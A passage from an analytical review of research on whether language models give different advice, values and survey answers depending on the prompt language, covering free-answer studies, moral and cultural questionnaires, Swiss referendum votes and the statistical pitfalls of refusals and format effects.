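More repetitions would help only up to a point. If a language has k wordings with n answers to each, the variance of its average is roughly

σ²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn)

where σ is the standard deviation between wordings and p is the share of family-first answers. Adding the variances for the two languages and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap, its typical size if there were no real difference. Suppose σ is 15 points and p is about a half. Two wordings with ten answers each give a standard error of about 22 points. Raising the number of answers to 1,000 per wording lowers it only to 15, because the model still answers the same two wordings. Ten wordings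 with ten answers each bring it down to about 10. So 100 answers per language spread over ten wordings are more informative than 2,000 spread over two.

Jain and Chopra ran a simpler control in a test of factual knowledge. They asked Qwen3-14B more than 750 questions in six languages about the cultures of 29 regions, then checked whether adding random strings of characters to the questions changed its accuracy as much as changing the language did. The strings had less effect. The test statistic, which grows with the differences between groups, was 1.0 for strings and 45.5 for languages. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance to the prompt would have had the same effect as changing the language. But random characters don't change a question's tone or emphasis as rewording does, so the control is less useful for questions about values.

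### Local advice from small open models

Jain and Chopra asked their 20 advice questions in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. Five open-weight models answered each question ten times in each language, for a total of 6,000 answers. The researchers translated the answers into English and asked a model judge to name the culture each one reflected: English or Western, Chinese, Indian, Brazilian, African or Jewish. For most answers, the judge picked the culture matching the prompt language.

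The prompt language left traces that survived translation, but it isn't clear that these were values. Most of the questions are about things like study plans, workouts, home remedies and marketing on Instagram. A week of vegetarian meals built around dal and paneer would reveal a Hindi prompt without implying anything about how to treat one's parents. The judge's instructions mentioned individualism, respect for hierarchy, idioms and references to tradition, but the judge gave a single label covering all of them. It also had no "neutral" option, so it had to assign even a generic sleep schedule to a culture. One could separate values from local references by replacing the foods, places and currencies with generic words and running the judge again.

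Differences in answer quality also complicate the comparison between languages. The same judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and those in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently scored lower than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. To check whether the judge was biased against a language, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher. This is a good check on the quality scores, but it doesn't validate the culture labels. A Hindi answer might omit an option because the model writes worse in Hindi, and a reader could mistake the omission for a cultural preference.

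The models were small to medium, with roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger of two models from the same family was more consistent in quality across languages, so the most capable chatbots may vary less by language than these models did.

### More uniform advice from larger chatbots

The 15 questions in The Argument produced much less variety. Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, put them to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, three times in each of six languages, and found most of the answers "strikingly similar". When a wife asked whether it was her fault that her husband had hit her, every model told her in every language that it wasn't, and pointed her to organisations that could help. In all six languages, ChatGPT recommended an open mind to a parent who didn't "believe in" homosexuality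 and asked what to say to a gay son.

Answers to the open questions varied more than answers to those that asked the models to agree or disagree. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT began with good manners, independence and hard work in Chinese, and with tolerance, independence and perseverance in English. Chinese tradition doesn't readily explain this difference, because DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently put tolerance and respect first when asked in Chinese. DeepSeek's answers did differ by language on a question about a sister who thinks it's too dangerous to attend a protest. It helped the user reassure her in both languages, but in Chinese it also tried to talk the user out of going. ChatGPT didn't discourage the user in Chinese, so language alone can't explain the difference.

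On borderline questions, the models sometimes refused to answer in English and French, and less often in Spanish, but generally answered in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese. A researcher who drops the refusals may therefore be comparing different sets of questions in different languages.

Piper warns against attributing random variation to culture. The small number of repetitions supports that warning, but also means the test could have missed real differences. Suppose a model recommends good manners in half its English answers and 80% of its Chinese ones. With three answers in each language, about a third of the time good manners would appear in no more Chinese answers than English ones. Developers probably take particular care over how models respond to domestic violence and discrimination, so agreement on those subjects may not extend to a question about two brothers and a house. Piper also noticed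 Claude reasoning in English before it replied in another language, which might account for some of the uniformity.

Piper's result is compatible with Jain and Chopra's. A model can quote rupees to one user and dollars to another while telling both to save more. A culture judge would see those answers as local, while a reader interested in the advice would see them as uniform. The difference in model size may also matter.

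Two other comparisons found similarly mixed results. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scored models on Hofstede's cultural dimensions after prompting them in English and Chinese. GPT's scores differed significantly between the two languages on uncertainty avoidance and long-term orientation, and DeepSeek's on acceptance of unequal power and long-term orientation. Most other dimensions and models showed no significant difference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used a model to classify free answers in five languages by comparing them with a balanced reference answer. In every language, most answers were secular and favoured self-expression, although people within each country disagreed widely. In Hindi, however, some models switched to traditional answers concerned with security; the paper's example is Llama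 3.1 8B, a small model.

### A Western outlook in Indonesian and Romanian

Answers that agree across languages can still favour one culture. Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, wrote the Asia Times article about the family dispute. He later questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian. The resulting study is titled *Epistemological Persistence in Multilingual AI*, according to the University of Puget Sound, where he teaches. "Epistemological persistence" is his term for a Western outlook that remains when the language changes.

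When Barkin asked about education using the Indonesian word *pendidikan*, the answers centred on personal autonomy, critical thinking and preparation for work. They largely left out the ethical discipline that Indonesian traditions of education emphasise. He also tested *malu*, which dictionaries translate as "shame" or "embarrassment" but which anthropologists describe as an awareness of one's place among other people. Someone might feel *malu* after speaking out of turn in front of elders, or when a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household. The models mentioned this social side when asked to define the word, but when Barkin used it in a scenario, all three treated it as a private emotion. One typical answer suggested managing it through self-reflection and building confidence.

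The contrast between definition and scenario is the most informative part of the study. The models had evidently learned what *malu* means to Indonesians, so missing knowledge can't explain the advice. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, by Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, describes a similar gap, in which models often give English-centred answers in other languages but much more local ones when the prompt supplies the cultural context. Anyone who only asks a model "What is *malu*?" will therefore overestimate how local its everyday advice is.

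Barkin's argument is weaker where it depends on what an Indonesian answer should contain. He compares the models' answers with scholars' accounts of Indonesian traditions, not with answers from present-day speakers, and parents in Jakarta might also talk about critical thinking and jobs.

Baluta found a comparable gap in Romanian. She ran 12 prompts three times each in English, French, Romanian, Spanish, Italian and German, collecting 216 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. One prompt asked for meaningful ways to honour an elderly relative who had died. The Romanian answers mentioned none of the Orthodox mourning customs a Romanian reader might expect, such as *parastas* (a memorial service), *pomană* (food or alms given in the dead person's name) or *coliva* (a sweet wheat dish). Baluta concluded that Claude had filled a culturally neutral template with Romanian words. The answers still differed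 slightly in emphasis. The Romanian ones began with telling neighbours and former colleagues and gave the dead person's faith a prominent place, while the German ones began with private memories.

A culturally neutral answer may be reasonable, since the prompt didn't mention religion and not all Romanian speakers are Orthodox. But Claude included plenty of local detail elsewhere. Asked how to support someone in distress, it gave a national helpline number only in German. When it described a rainy city in Romanian, it wrote that umbrellas bloomed like mushrooms after rain, which Baluta recognised as a folk simile. She infers that Claude uses cultural knowledge unevenly, more readily in creative writing than in advice about rituals.

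Some of Baluta's other contrasts have weaker evidence. When explaining how neural networks learn, Claude used throwing darts as a comparison in German, tasting wine in Romanian and estimating flat prices in French. Baluta calls these comparisons culturally resonant, but her main analysis used only the first of three runs, and a model might pick a different comparison each time even in one language. She also reports that French answers were 30% longer than German ones (266 words against 205). Part of that gap is probably due to spelling, since many compounds are written as one word in German but several in French.

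### DeepSeek-R1 in English, Chinese and Hindi

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found local answers of the kind missing from the responses to Baluta's mourning prompt. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that shows its reasoning before it answers, four questions of their own in English, Chinese and Hindi, and read the free answers. One question was how to take blessings from one's elders before an auspicious task. The English answer covered Hindu, East Asian, Islamic and Western customs, while the Chinese answer covered only Chinese customs and the Hindi answer only Indian ones.

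The model may simply be making a sensible guess about the user. Someone who writes in Hindi about elders' blessings probably wants to know the Indian custom, while someone who writes in English could live anywhere. So the answers show the model adapting its information to the language, but testing whether it also values elders differently would require a different question. The researchers also used ten open questions on each of nine cultural dimensions. In those, the Chinese answers did favour hierarchy and in-group collectivism, which includes loyalty to one's family or organisation, more strongly than the English ones.

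Other Chinese answers had a political slant. In one dilemma, the model had to decide whether Auroria, a fictional country, should share its clean energy technology with a hostile neighbour, also fictional. The model answered yes in both languages. The English answer appealed to the greater good, while the Chinese answer cited China's commitment to "a community with a shared future for mankind", a government slogan, even though China had no part in the story. The model could have learned the slogan from official texts in the corpus or from the company's later training. Either way, it is little evidence of how Chinese people advise their friends.

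### The nearest evidence on love, loyalty, bravery and conflict

No published study seems to collect and code models' free answers to questions on all four themes in several languages. Won and Hu come closest on love and conflict. They collected 600 real questions from an online forum about interpersonal problems, 150 each on relationships, family, friends and work, and put them to eight models in 13 languages. GPT-4o then rated the answers, in English translation where necessary, for qualities including directness, concreteness and attention to other people's feelings. In a separate task, the models had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct course such as mediation or compromise.

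The main comparison was between two conditions. In one, the model received the question in another language, such as Korean, and answered in that language. In the other, it received the question in English with instructions to answer as a native Korean speaker, for example. One user's boyfriend answered every criticism with "I didn't mean to". Answering in Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship, and in the separate task it chose the less direct course. As a "Korean speaker" writing in English, it told the user to demand that he take responsibility, and chose confrontation. Across all the questions and languages, the persona made models more likely to choose confrontation, and their advice was less concrete and less attentive to feelings. Translation might explain some of the difference in style, because only the answers in other languages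 were translated, but it can't easily explain the change in the chosen action.

Asking a model to play a native speaker therefore can't replace translating the questions. Won and Hu warn that neither kind of answer is evidence about real Koreans, because they didn't put the questions to any Korean people.

Marjanović and colleagues included a dilemma about loyalty, in which Timmy must choose between attending a friend's wedding and fixing an urgent software fault that threatens customers' privacy. They give no separate result for it, and without counts for each dilemma, their summaries of the moral dilemmas are hard to reconcile. They report in one place that DeepSeek-R1 put professional fidelity above kindness and autonomy in both English and Chinese, and in another that it put personal trust above professional duty in English.

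Powdthavee's study has clearer numbers, although they are ratings on a five-point scale rather than free answers. Six models judged moral dilemmas in nine languages. Their ratings varied less by language for a group of purely personal dilemmas, including conflicts of loyalty, than for dilemmas that hinted at corrupt or failing institutions. Among the institutional dilemmas told without explicit cues, ratings varied least for two about favouring relatives over merit, with standard deviations between languages of 0.04 and 0.05. These figures average the six models, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

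There is the least evidence about bravery. None of these studies addresses what courage requires, and the closest case is an employee who disagrees with a superior or a colleague. Barkin cites research in which Chinese models tended to recommend silence or indirect phrasing in a workplace disagreement, while Western models recommended correcting the other person directly but in private. This difference is between models from different developers, so it doesn't show whether any one model would give braver advice in English than in Chinese.

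## Questionnaires and rating scales

Many researchers ask the model to rate a statement numerically or choose from a short list, because free-form answers are slow and hard to code consistently. A program can average these ratings and choices in any language without a model judge. People in dozens of countries have also answered many of these questionnaires, so researchers can compare the model's scores with human ones.

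A rating leaves out most of what a free answer would reveal. Suppose a model gives 3 out of 5 to "You should report a friend who has stolen from his employer." The 3 could mean that the answer depends on how much he took, that you and your friend should go to the police together, or that the model is avoiding the question. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) also point out that it is unclear whether a model's profile on a human questionnaire matches what it expresses to real users.

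### Loyalty on a five-point scale

People who take the Moral Foundations Questionnaire rate how well 36 statements fit them or their opinions, where 1 means not at all and 5 means extremely well. The statements cover six areas of morality, called foundations: care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match contributions), loyalty, authority and purity. A person's score for a foundation is the average of their ratings for its six statements.

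Three of the six loyalty statements concern one's country: children should learn to be loyal to it, it is upsetting when people lack that loyalty, and everyone should defend it if called upon. Two are about loving one's community and feeling proud when one of its members wins an international competition. The last says that a sports team's strength comes from its members' loyalty to each other. None is about a friend in trouble, so the scale is closer to the Chinese concept of *zhong* (loyalty to a state or superior) than to *yiqi* (loyalty between friends). A model could score 5 for loyalty and still advise a user to report a friend to the authorities.

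Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the questionnaire to four models in eight languages, 100 times per language. OpenAI's two models had these average loyalty scores:

| Language | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.06 | 3.92 |
| French | 4.28 | 3.75 |
| Russian | 4.40 | 3.79 |
| Spanish | 2.46 | 3.21 |
| Arabic | 2.78 | 3.68 |
| Chinese | 3.41 | 3.21 |
| Farsi | 3.38 | 3.89 |
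| Japanese | 3.40 | 3.61 |

The other two were small open models. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.36 across the first four languages in the table and 2.67 across the last four, while Mistral NeMo averaged 3.14 and 2.68.

Both OpenAI models scored higher for loyalty in English than in Chinese, by 0.65 and 0.71 points. This goes against the usual contrast between individualist English speakers and collectivist Chinese speakers. But both models also scored higher in English on each of the other five foundations, so they may rate any statement higher in English. Survey researchers call this a response style, and commonly correct for it by subtracting each respondent's average over all the statements from their scores. With Aksoy's figures, this correction shrinks the loyalty gap between English and Chinese to about 0.1 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.2 for GPT-4o-mini. The widest gap in the table, between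 Russian and Spanish in GPT-3.5-Turbo, falls from 1.94 to about 0.4.

The remedy would also erase a real difference if speakers of one language cared more about all six foundations. But a difference across all six seems more likely to come from how the answer labels were translated. Aksoy used official translations of the statements but machine-translated the instructions, which contain the labels, and had native speakers check them. If the Spanish for "describes me fairly well" sounds a little stronger than the English, every Spanish score will drop.

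Aksoy concluded that the models adapt to each language and don't impose English moral norms on the others. The scores show only that the answers vary, and an answer that differs from the English one isn't necessarily closer to local opinion. Aksoy also compared the models with people, using 100 respondents for each of six languages. The OpenAI models' loyalty scores did not differ significantly from the human ones, while those of the two open models did. But this test seems to pool the languages, so a score that is too high in one could offset a score that is too low in another. Aksoy reports that both OpenAI models deviated substantially in Japanese.

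### Is a model more collectivist in Chinese?

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) found the contrast that was missing from Aksoy's loyalty scores. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, tests two ideas from cultural psychology. The first is that Americans tend to be independent, putting personal goals first, while Chinese people tend to be interdependent, giving more weight to relationships and shared norms. The second is that Americans tend to think analytically, explaining behaviour by personal traits and relying on formal logic, while Chinese people think more holistically and pay more attention to context. For each measure, the researchers collected 100 answers in English and 100 in Chinese from both OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025).

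Four of the seven tasks measured social orientation. Three of these were scales, and MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* quotes one of their statements, "I respect decisions made by my group". The fourth used pairs of circles that ranged from separate to almost fully overlapping, and the models chose the pair that best represented someone's relationship with family, friends, relatives or colleagues.

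The other three tasks measured thinking style, and *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) gives examples. The models rated how far personality or circumstances explained someone's behaviour. They also judged valid but implausible arguments, such as that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants and all things made of plants are healthy. Finally, they estimated how likely certain changes were, such as two kindergarteners who fight becoming lovers as adults.

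On every task, the Chinese answers were more interdependent or more holistic. The models chose circles with more overlap, blamed circumstances more, rejected the implausible arguments more often and expected more change. The difference also appeared in a practical recommendation, when GPT was asked to choose an insurance slogan. It leaned towards "Your future, your peace of mind" in English and "Your family's future, your promise" in Chinese.

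In *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) objected that two models and 4 to 12 items per task were too few to support a general claim. They also complained that the original researchers had not released their items, many of which probably came from published scales that the models could have seen in training. They ran a larger version of the study with four American and four Chinese models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE.

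| Task | Lu, Song and Zhang: items | Their result in Chinese | Sun and Wang: items | Their result in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collectivism scales | 21 | More interdependent | 60 | No overall difference; DeepSeek and Qwen slightly higher |
| Overlapping circles | Four kinds of relationship | More overlap | 4 | Only ERNIE differed, as in the original |
| Causes of behaviour | 12 | More weight on circumstances | 30 | No overall difference; Qwen higher, GPT and ERNIE lower |
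| Implausible arguments | 4 | More rejections | 30 | No difference |
| Expected change | 4 | More change | 30 | No overall difference; GPT higher, Kimi lower |

Sun and Wang concluded that the original findings were fragile and depended on particular models and tasks. Part of their evidence is persuasive. In the 60-item task, a model rated from 0 to 1 how likely a situation was to improve. Changing the prompt language moved the average by 0.005, while adding a remark about how people grow and change moved it by 0.165, about thirty times as much. The remark's effect shows that the ratings were sensitive to the prompt, which makes the small shift between languages better evidence that language had little influence on this task.

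But that task has little to do with collectivism. Sun and Wang didn't have the original items and had to write their own, so they replaced the three collectivism scales with scenarios. In one, two people are in conflict over a disagreement, and the model rates how likely their relationship is to improve. The answer measures optimism about change. A model could rate reconciliation equally likely in both languages and still score higher on respect for group decisions in Chinese. The circles were the only close retest of social orientation, and ERNIE's result on them matched its earlier one.

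The prompts may also have suppressed the effect. Sun and Wang required a reason for every rating, which could make a model's answers more careful and more uniform. Their sample instructions also discouraged cultural assumptions by telling the model to use only the information in the scenario, to assume nothing about unstated details such as cultural background, and to choose the neutral rating if the scenario said too little.

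The task on causes of behaviour has a worse problem, because models were told in both languages to answer as an "average Chinese person". Lu, Song and Zhang had already found that a similar role made English answers resemble Chinese ones, which also suggests the gap here would be small. Sun and Wang's averages also combine ratings of personality with ratings of circumstances. If a model raised one set of ratings and lowered the other, the average might not change.

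The null result on implausible arguments is hard to interpret because Sun and Wang describe the task in one place as a test of whether a conclusion seems acceptable, and in another as a test of whether it follows logically. Their appendix reports accuracy on "knowledge" and "reasoning" questions.

The models also differed in ways the overall averages do not show. GPT-4.1's score for expected change rose from 3.50 in English to 3.73 in Chinese, the direction Lu, Song and Zhang had found, while Kimi's fell from 3.93 to 3.63. The mean change across the eight models was almost zero, but the typical model's score moved up or down by about 0.15 points. Across the four main tasks, 7 of the 32 combinations of model and task showed a significant language effect, where chance would produce one or two. Scores were higher in Chinese in four of the seven and lower in three. These results are good evidence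 against a general Chinese tendency in these models, but weak evidence that language has no effect.

The two sides also appear to use different yardsticks for the size of an effect. Zhang and Lu told Dolan that their effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. The usual measure, which Sun and Wang report, is Cohen's d:

d = (average in Chinese − average in English) / s

Here s is the typical spread of the scores. In the original study the scores seem to come from repeated runs of one model, while in the replication they are answers to different items. Suppose a model averages 4.5 in English and 4.7 in Chinese on a seven-point scale. If the spread across runs is 0.2, d is 1, a large effect. If the spread across items is 1, the same gap gives a d of 0.2, a small effect. According to Sun and Wang, the original study ran at temperature 0, where a model almost always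 picks its most probable token. Repeated runs then vary very little, so even a slight shift can produce a large d.

The size of the gap between languages matters as well as its statistical significance. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, a study of mental health advice, ChatGPT-4o rated a described person's depression at 68.2 on average in English and 66.7 in Chinese. This difference was highly statistically significant because there were 400 answers and they varied by only about four points, but no user would notice it. The model's likelihood of recommending a therapist fell from 81.2 in English to 72.3 in Chinese, which could matter to the person asking.

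Lu, Song and Zhang do not seem to have published a reply to the critique. *Nature Human Behaviour* rejected the critique, telling Sun and Wang that it did not challenge the paper's conclusions fundamentally enough. Zhang and Lu told Dolan in January 2026 that they expected similar patterns in other models, but urged caution about generalising beyond the two they had tested, GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5. They also said that the models don't have a culture as people do, and probably reproduce patterns in their training text.

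A test by other researchers the same month partly supports both sides. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, gave GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 eight tasks, some with images, and collected 100 answers for each model in each language. When the models rated ten possible reasons for a colleague's persistent lateness, the differences between languages matched those between North Americans and East Asians, as Lu, Song and Zhang would predict. But the models did not reproduce the human difference when asked which two of a seagull, the sky and a dog belong together, and English prompts drew more attention to context than Chinese ones, the reverse of the human pattern. In tasks about emotion, the models often gave uniformly cheerful answers, which Hu and colleagues attribute to post-training. A rating scale can't show a difference between languages if every answer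 is at the cheerful end.

Models can also give similar answers in two languages whose speakers clearly differ. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested how people and models interpret words like "this" and "that" from their own and another person's viewpoint. In one condition, 86% of Chinese speakers chose a particular option, compared with 62.5% of English speakers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices differed by at most six percentage points between the languages across four conditions. The task is about grammar and perspective, so the result doesn't settle disputes about values.

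The safest conclusion for now is that two older models gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese on a small set of items. Neither side has shown how far this result generalizes, because nobody outside the original team has run the original items on the old or new models.

### More languages and other scales

*LLMs and Cultural Values* tested ten models on 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey in 11 languages, with four versions of each prompt. Native speakers corrected the translations. The models gave 332,640 answers in total, including answers to prompts that requested a particular country's perspective.

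*LLMs and Cultural Values* found that all ten models, wherever they came from, leaned towards the values of the same few countries: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Changing the prompt language moved their answers somewhat towards the views of that language's speakers but didn't remove this lean. Naming a country in the prompt helped more.

The models were fairly neutral on most topics and took progressive positions on some, such as social tolerance. Neutral answers make a model's closeness to a country hard to interpret. If people in one country average 5.5 on a ten-point question and people in another average 9, a model that picks 5 as a neutral answer will seem to share the first country's values. Some of the apparent closeness could arise this way, particularly on questions where a country's average is near the middle because its people disagree.

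Models from different companies can also move in opposite directions, as GPT and Kimi did on expected change. Suppose that on a personality test, one company's model scored lower for openness (curiosity and interest in new ideas) in Chinese than in English, while another's scored higher. If Chinese text in general expressed a less open outlook than English text, both scores should have fallen. Neither score could therefore be taken as "the Chinese view", though the corpus could still have influenced both, because the two companies may have used very different Chinese texts or post-training.

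The translation of a single word can produce a gap between languages. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, seven models rated humans and AI on several qualities in English and Chinese. In English they rated humans higher for emotional perceptiveness and AI higher for productivity, but neither difference was significant in Chinese. A back-translation check had flagged only the Chinese terms for these two qualities, because the term for productivity meant efficiency more than output, and the term for emotional perceptiveness meant consideration for others more than sensitivity to their emotions. There was also a smaller gap between the languages on intrinsic worth, although the translation of that term had passed the check.

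### One country's votes in four languages

In Switzerland, researchers can change the language while keeping the country and the question the same. Before each national referendum, the government sends voters a booklet about the proposals, with official versions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models the booklets' short summaries for 48 votes held between March 2021 and March 2026 and asked for a yes or no.

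| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
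| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.4 changed its answer on only one of the 48 votes, while Mistral changed its answer on half. However, a model can score high on consistency by nearly always giving the same answer. If Grok had voted at random in each language, but with the same low rates of yes votes, it would still have given four matching answers about 61% of the time. For GPT-5.4 the figure would be 13%, so its 97.9% consistency is much more impressive than Grok's 83.3%.

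However, GPT-5.4's consistency across languages may come partly from memorized results. Its votes in German matched the actual result 97.9% of the time, and most of these referendums were in the news before the model existed. A model that votes for whichever side it recalls winning will be consistent in every language without applying any political view. Barmettler compared referendums held before and after models' release dates and found no significant drop in agreement with the results. But the detailed figures are for Command A and Llama, with only eight later referendums each, so they don't rule out memorization in GPT-5.4.

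The less consistent models can be used to test the cultural explanation. German- and French-speaking Swiss have long voted differently on subjects such as welfare and relations with the European Union. If a model had absorbed those differences from the texts in each language, its German and French answers should diverge most on the proposals that most divided the German- and French-speaking cantons. Barmettler found no significant correlation between the two sets of differences, and the estimate was slightly negative (−0.23). With 48 votes, the test had only a 55% chance of detecting a moderate correlation, but there was no evidence that the models' answers matched the country's linguistic divide. Barmettler attributes their shifts to uneven processing of the languages.

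### Refusals and averages

Mistral's 82% yes rate in Romansh is partly an artefact of refusals. It declined to answer 20 of the 48 questions in that language, and said yes to about 23 of the other 28. If r is the share of questions refused and y is the share of yes among the answers given, the rate over all questions could be anywhere between

(1 − r)y and (1 − r)y + r

For Mistral, that is between 48% and 90%. Counting every refusal as a no vote gives the lower figure, which removes much of the gap with the other languages.

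Refusals are most misleading when a model declines some kinds of question more than others. For example, a model might rate the three loyalty statements about one's country at 2 and the other three at 4 in both English and Hindi, which gives a loyalty score of 3 in each language if it answers them all. If it refuses the statements about one's country in Hindi, the average of its remaining Hindi answers is 4, and it will seem more loyal in Hindi than in English.

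Refusal rates often vary this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the Swiss questions in German when it was given only the summaries, but 54% in Romansh, and 13% when it was given the full booklet text. In a March 2026 test, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, two GPT and two Claude models scored social topics from 0 to 100 in four languages, 20 times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored nearly everything between about 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times. It therefore has no Hindi average, and leaving Hindi out makes the model look more consistent across languages than it was.

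Researchers have handled refusals in several ways, none of them ideal. Barmettler dropped them when comparing the votes across languages. In a separate political questionnaire, he replaced missing answers with the midpoint of the scale, which makes a model that refuses to answer look moderate. Aksoy tried to prevent refusals by forbidding the models to use words such as "cannot", "unable" and "however". This yields more answers, but they may be opinions the models might not have given otherwise. It seems best to report refusal rates separately for each language and to compare scores only on questions the model answered in every language.

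### What survives a change of format

A questionnaire's format can also influence a model's answers. Earlier research reviewed in *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, and that rewording a question or requiring an answer on a fixed scale can change the result. Hu and colleagues cite Khan and colleagues (2025), among others, for the stronger claim that changing the prompt format shifts models' answers by more than human cultures differ from each other. However, one study in the same review found that larger models were relatively consistent across paraphrases and translations, though less so on controversial topics, which are the ones that interest people looking for cultural assumptions.

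Barmettler's two political tests show that results can depend heavily on the kind of question. On a Swiss questionnaire about policy proposals, with four answers from yes to no, 66 models generally agreed most with left-wing parties. On the referendums, most of the eight models agreed most with centrist parties. Barmettler suspects that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when asked about a specific bill. If something similar holds for loyalty, a model's high score on "everyone should love their own community" would be weak evidence of the advice it gives when loyalty requires a sacrifice.

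Such results make it hard to treat a single score, such as GPT-4o-mini's 3.92 for loyalty in English, as a fact about the model. Comparisons between languages are more reliable.

A preference for the first option cancels out when comparing two languages if it is equally strong in both, but a format effect that is stronger in one language can be mistaken for a cultural difference. Llama voted yes on 94% of the proposals in Italian and on 54% to 65% in the other languages. This looks more like a tendency to answer yes in Italian than greater support for the proposals. Reversing the question, so that yes means rejecting the proposal, would distinguish the two. With rating scales, a researcher can reverse the order of the options or replace the numbers with words in every language and check whether the difference between languages keeps its direction. According to MIT Sloan, Lu, Song and Zhang's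 results held across prompt formats in both of their models, which makes the results more credible.

Even without such checks, a habit of giving low numbers in Arabic, like the one that may explain GPT-3.5-Turbo's Spanish scores, could not explain the March 2026 ratings of social topics, because some scores rose while others fell. When the prompt was in Arabic, the four models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to religion, Islam and Christianity. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech were comparatively stable. However, the prompt asked how "important and positive" each topic was for society, which combines two questions. A model might score religion higher in Arabic because religion matters more in Arabic-speaking societies, without rating it as any more positive than it does in English.

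## Dilemmas and stories checked against people's answers

When a model answers differently in two languages, the difference may match a real one between the people who speak them, exaggerate it, or follow a stereotype. Researchers can't tell which from the model's answers alone. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 14,400 dilemmas around topics from the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of China's Communist Party, and translated them from Chinese into five other languages. Each dilemma has one option that upholds an officially promoted value, such as patriotism or the rule of law, and one that conflicts with it. Mistral-7B, a small model trained mainly on English text, scored 88 for agreement with the official values in English and 91 in Russian, but only 64 in Chinese. Perhaps Chinese speakers support these values less than Russian speakers do, or perhaps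 the model just reads Chinese badly. Checking the scores would require people's answers to the same dilemmas.

A few studies do have human answers, though they vary in how closely the people's task resembled the model's.

### Advice with and without a country label

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?", to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Several are close to the themes of love, loyalty and bravery. In one, the asker's family has started planning the asker's wedding to someone who is well educated and financially secure, but for whom the asker feels nothing. In another, the asker has found out that a close relative is seriously harming people outside the family, and reporting it would ruin the relative's life. In a third, an eldest child with ageing parents has a job offer from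 abroad. In a fourth, an employee is certain the manager is wrong but works where open objection counts as disrespect.

The audit covered ten countries and nine languages (seven according to its summary) and used Google Translate. Two other models rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the answer's score was the average of the two ratings. The two models' ratings correlated at only 0.575, so a single score is rough.

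A model given a prompt in Hindi can respond both to the Hindi words and to the strong hint that the writer lives in India. Jeripity Venkata separated the two by varying the prompt language independently of a country label, a sentence such as "I am from India".

| Condition | Prompt language | Country label | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | No | 4.23 |
| 2 | Local | No | 3.94 |
| 3 | Local | Yes | 3.74 |
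| 4 | English | Yes | 3.71 |

The first condition needed only one run for each dilemma and model, which gave 30 answers. The other three each produced 270, for a total of 840 across all four conditions.

Comparing conditions 3 and 4 shows the effect of the language, because the user names the same country in both, and comparing 2 and 3 shows the effect of the label. On average, the label lowered the score by 0.20 points and the language hardly changed it. The separation isn't perfect, since a model might reasonably treat an Indian who writes in English as a different sort of person from one who writes in Hindi, perhaps richer or more urban.

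The average effect of language was small, but some models shifted in opposite directions. When the country was stated, Claude's advice was 0.144 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.139 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's was 0.094 points more individualist, but this difference was not statistically significant. Jeripity Venkata concluded that GPT-5.4 responds to the stated country regardless of the language.

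The evidence for three distinct patterns is weak. The p-values for Claude and Gemini were 0.017 and 0.034, and neither is below 0.0167, the threshold after the usual correction for running three tests. GPT-5.4's shift was in the same direction as Gemini's and two-thirds as large, so the audit doesn't show that these two models differ.

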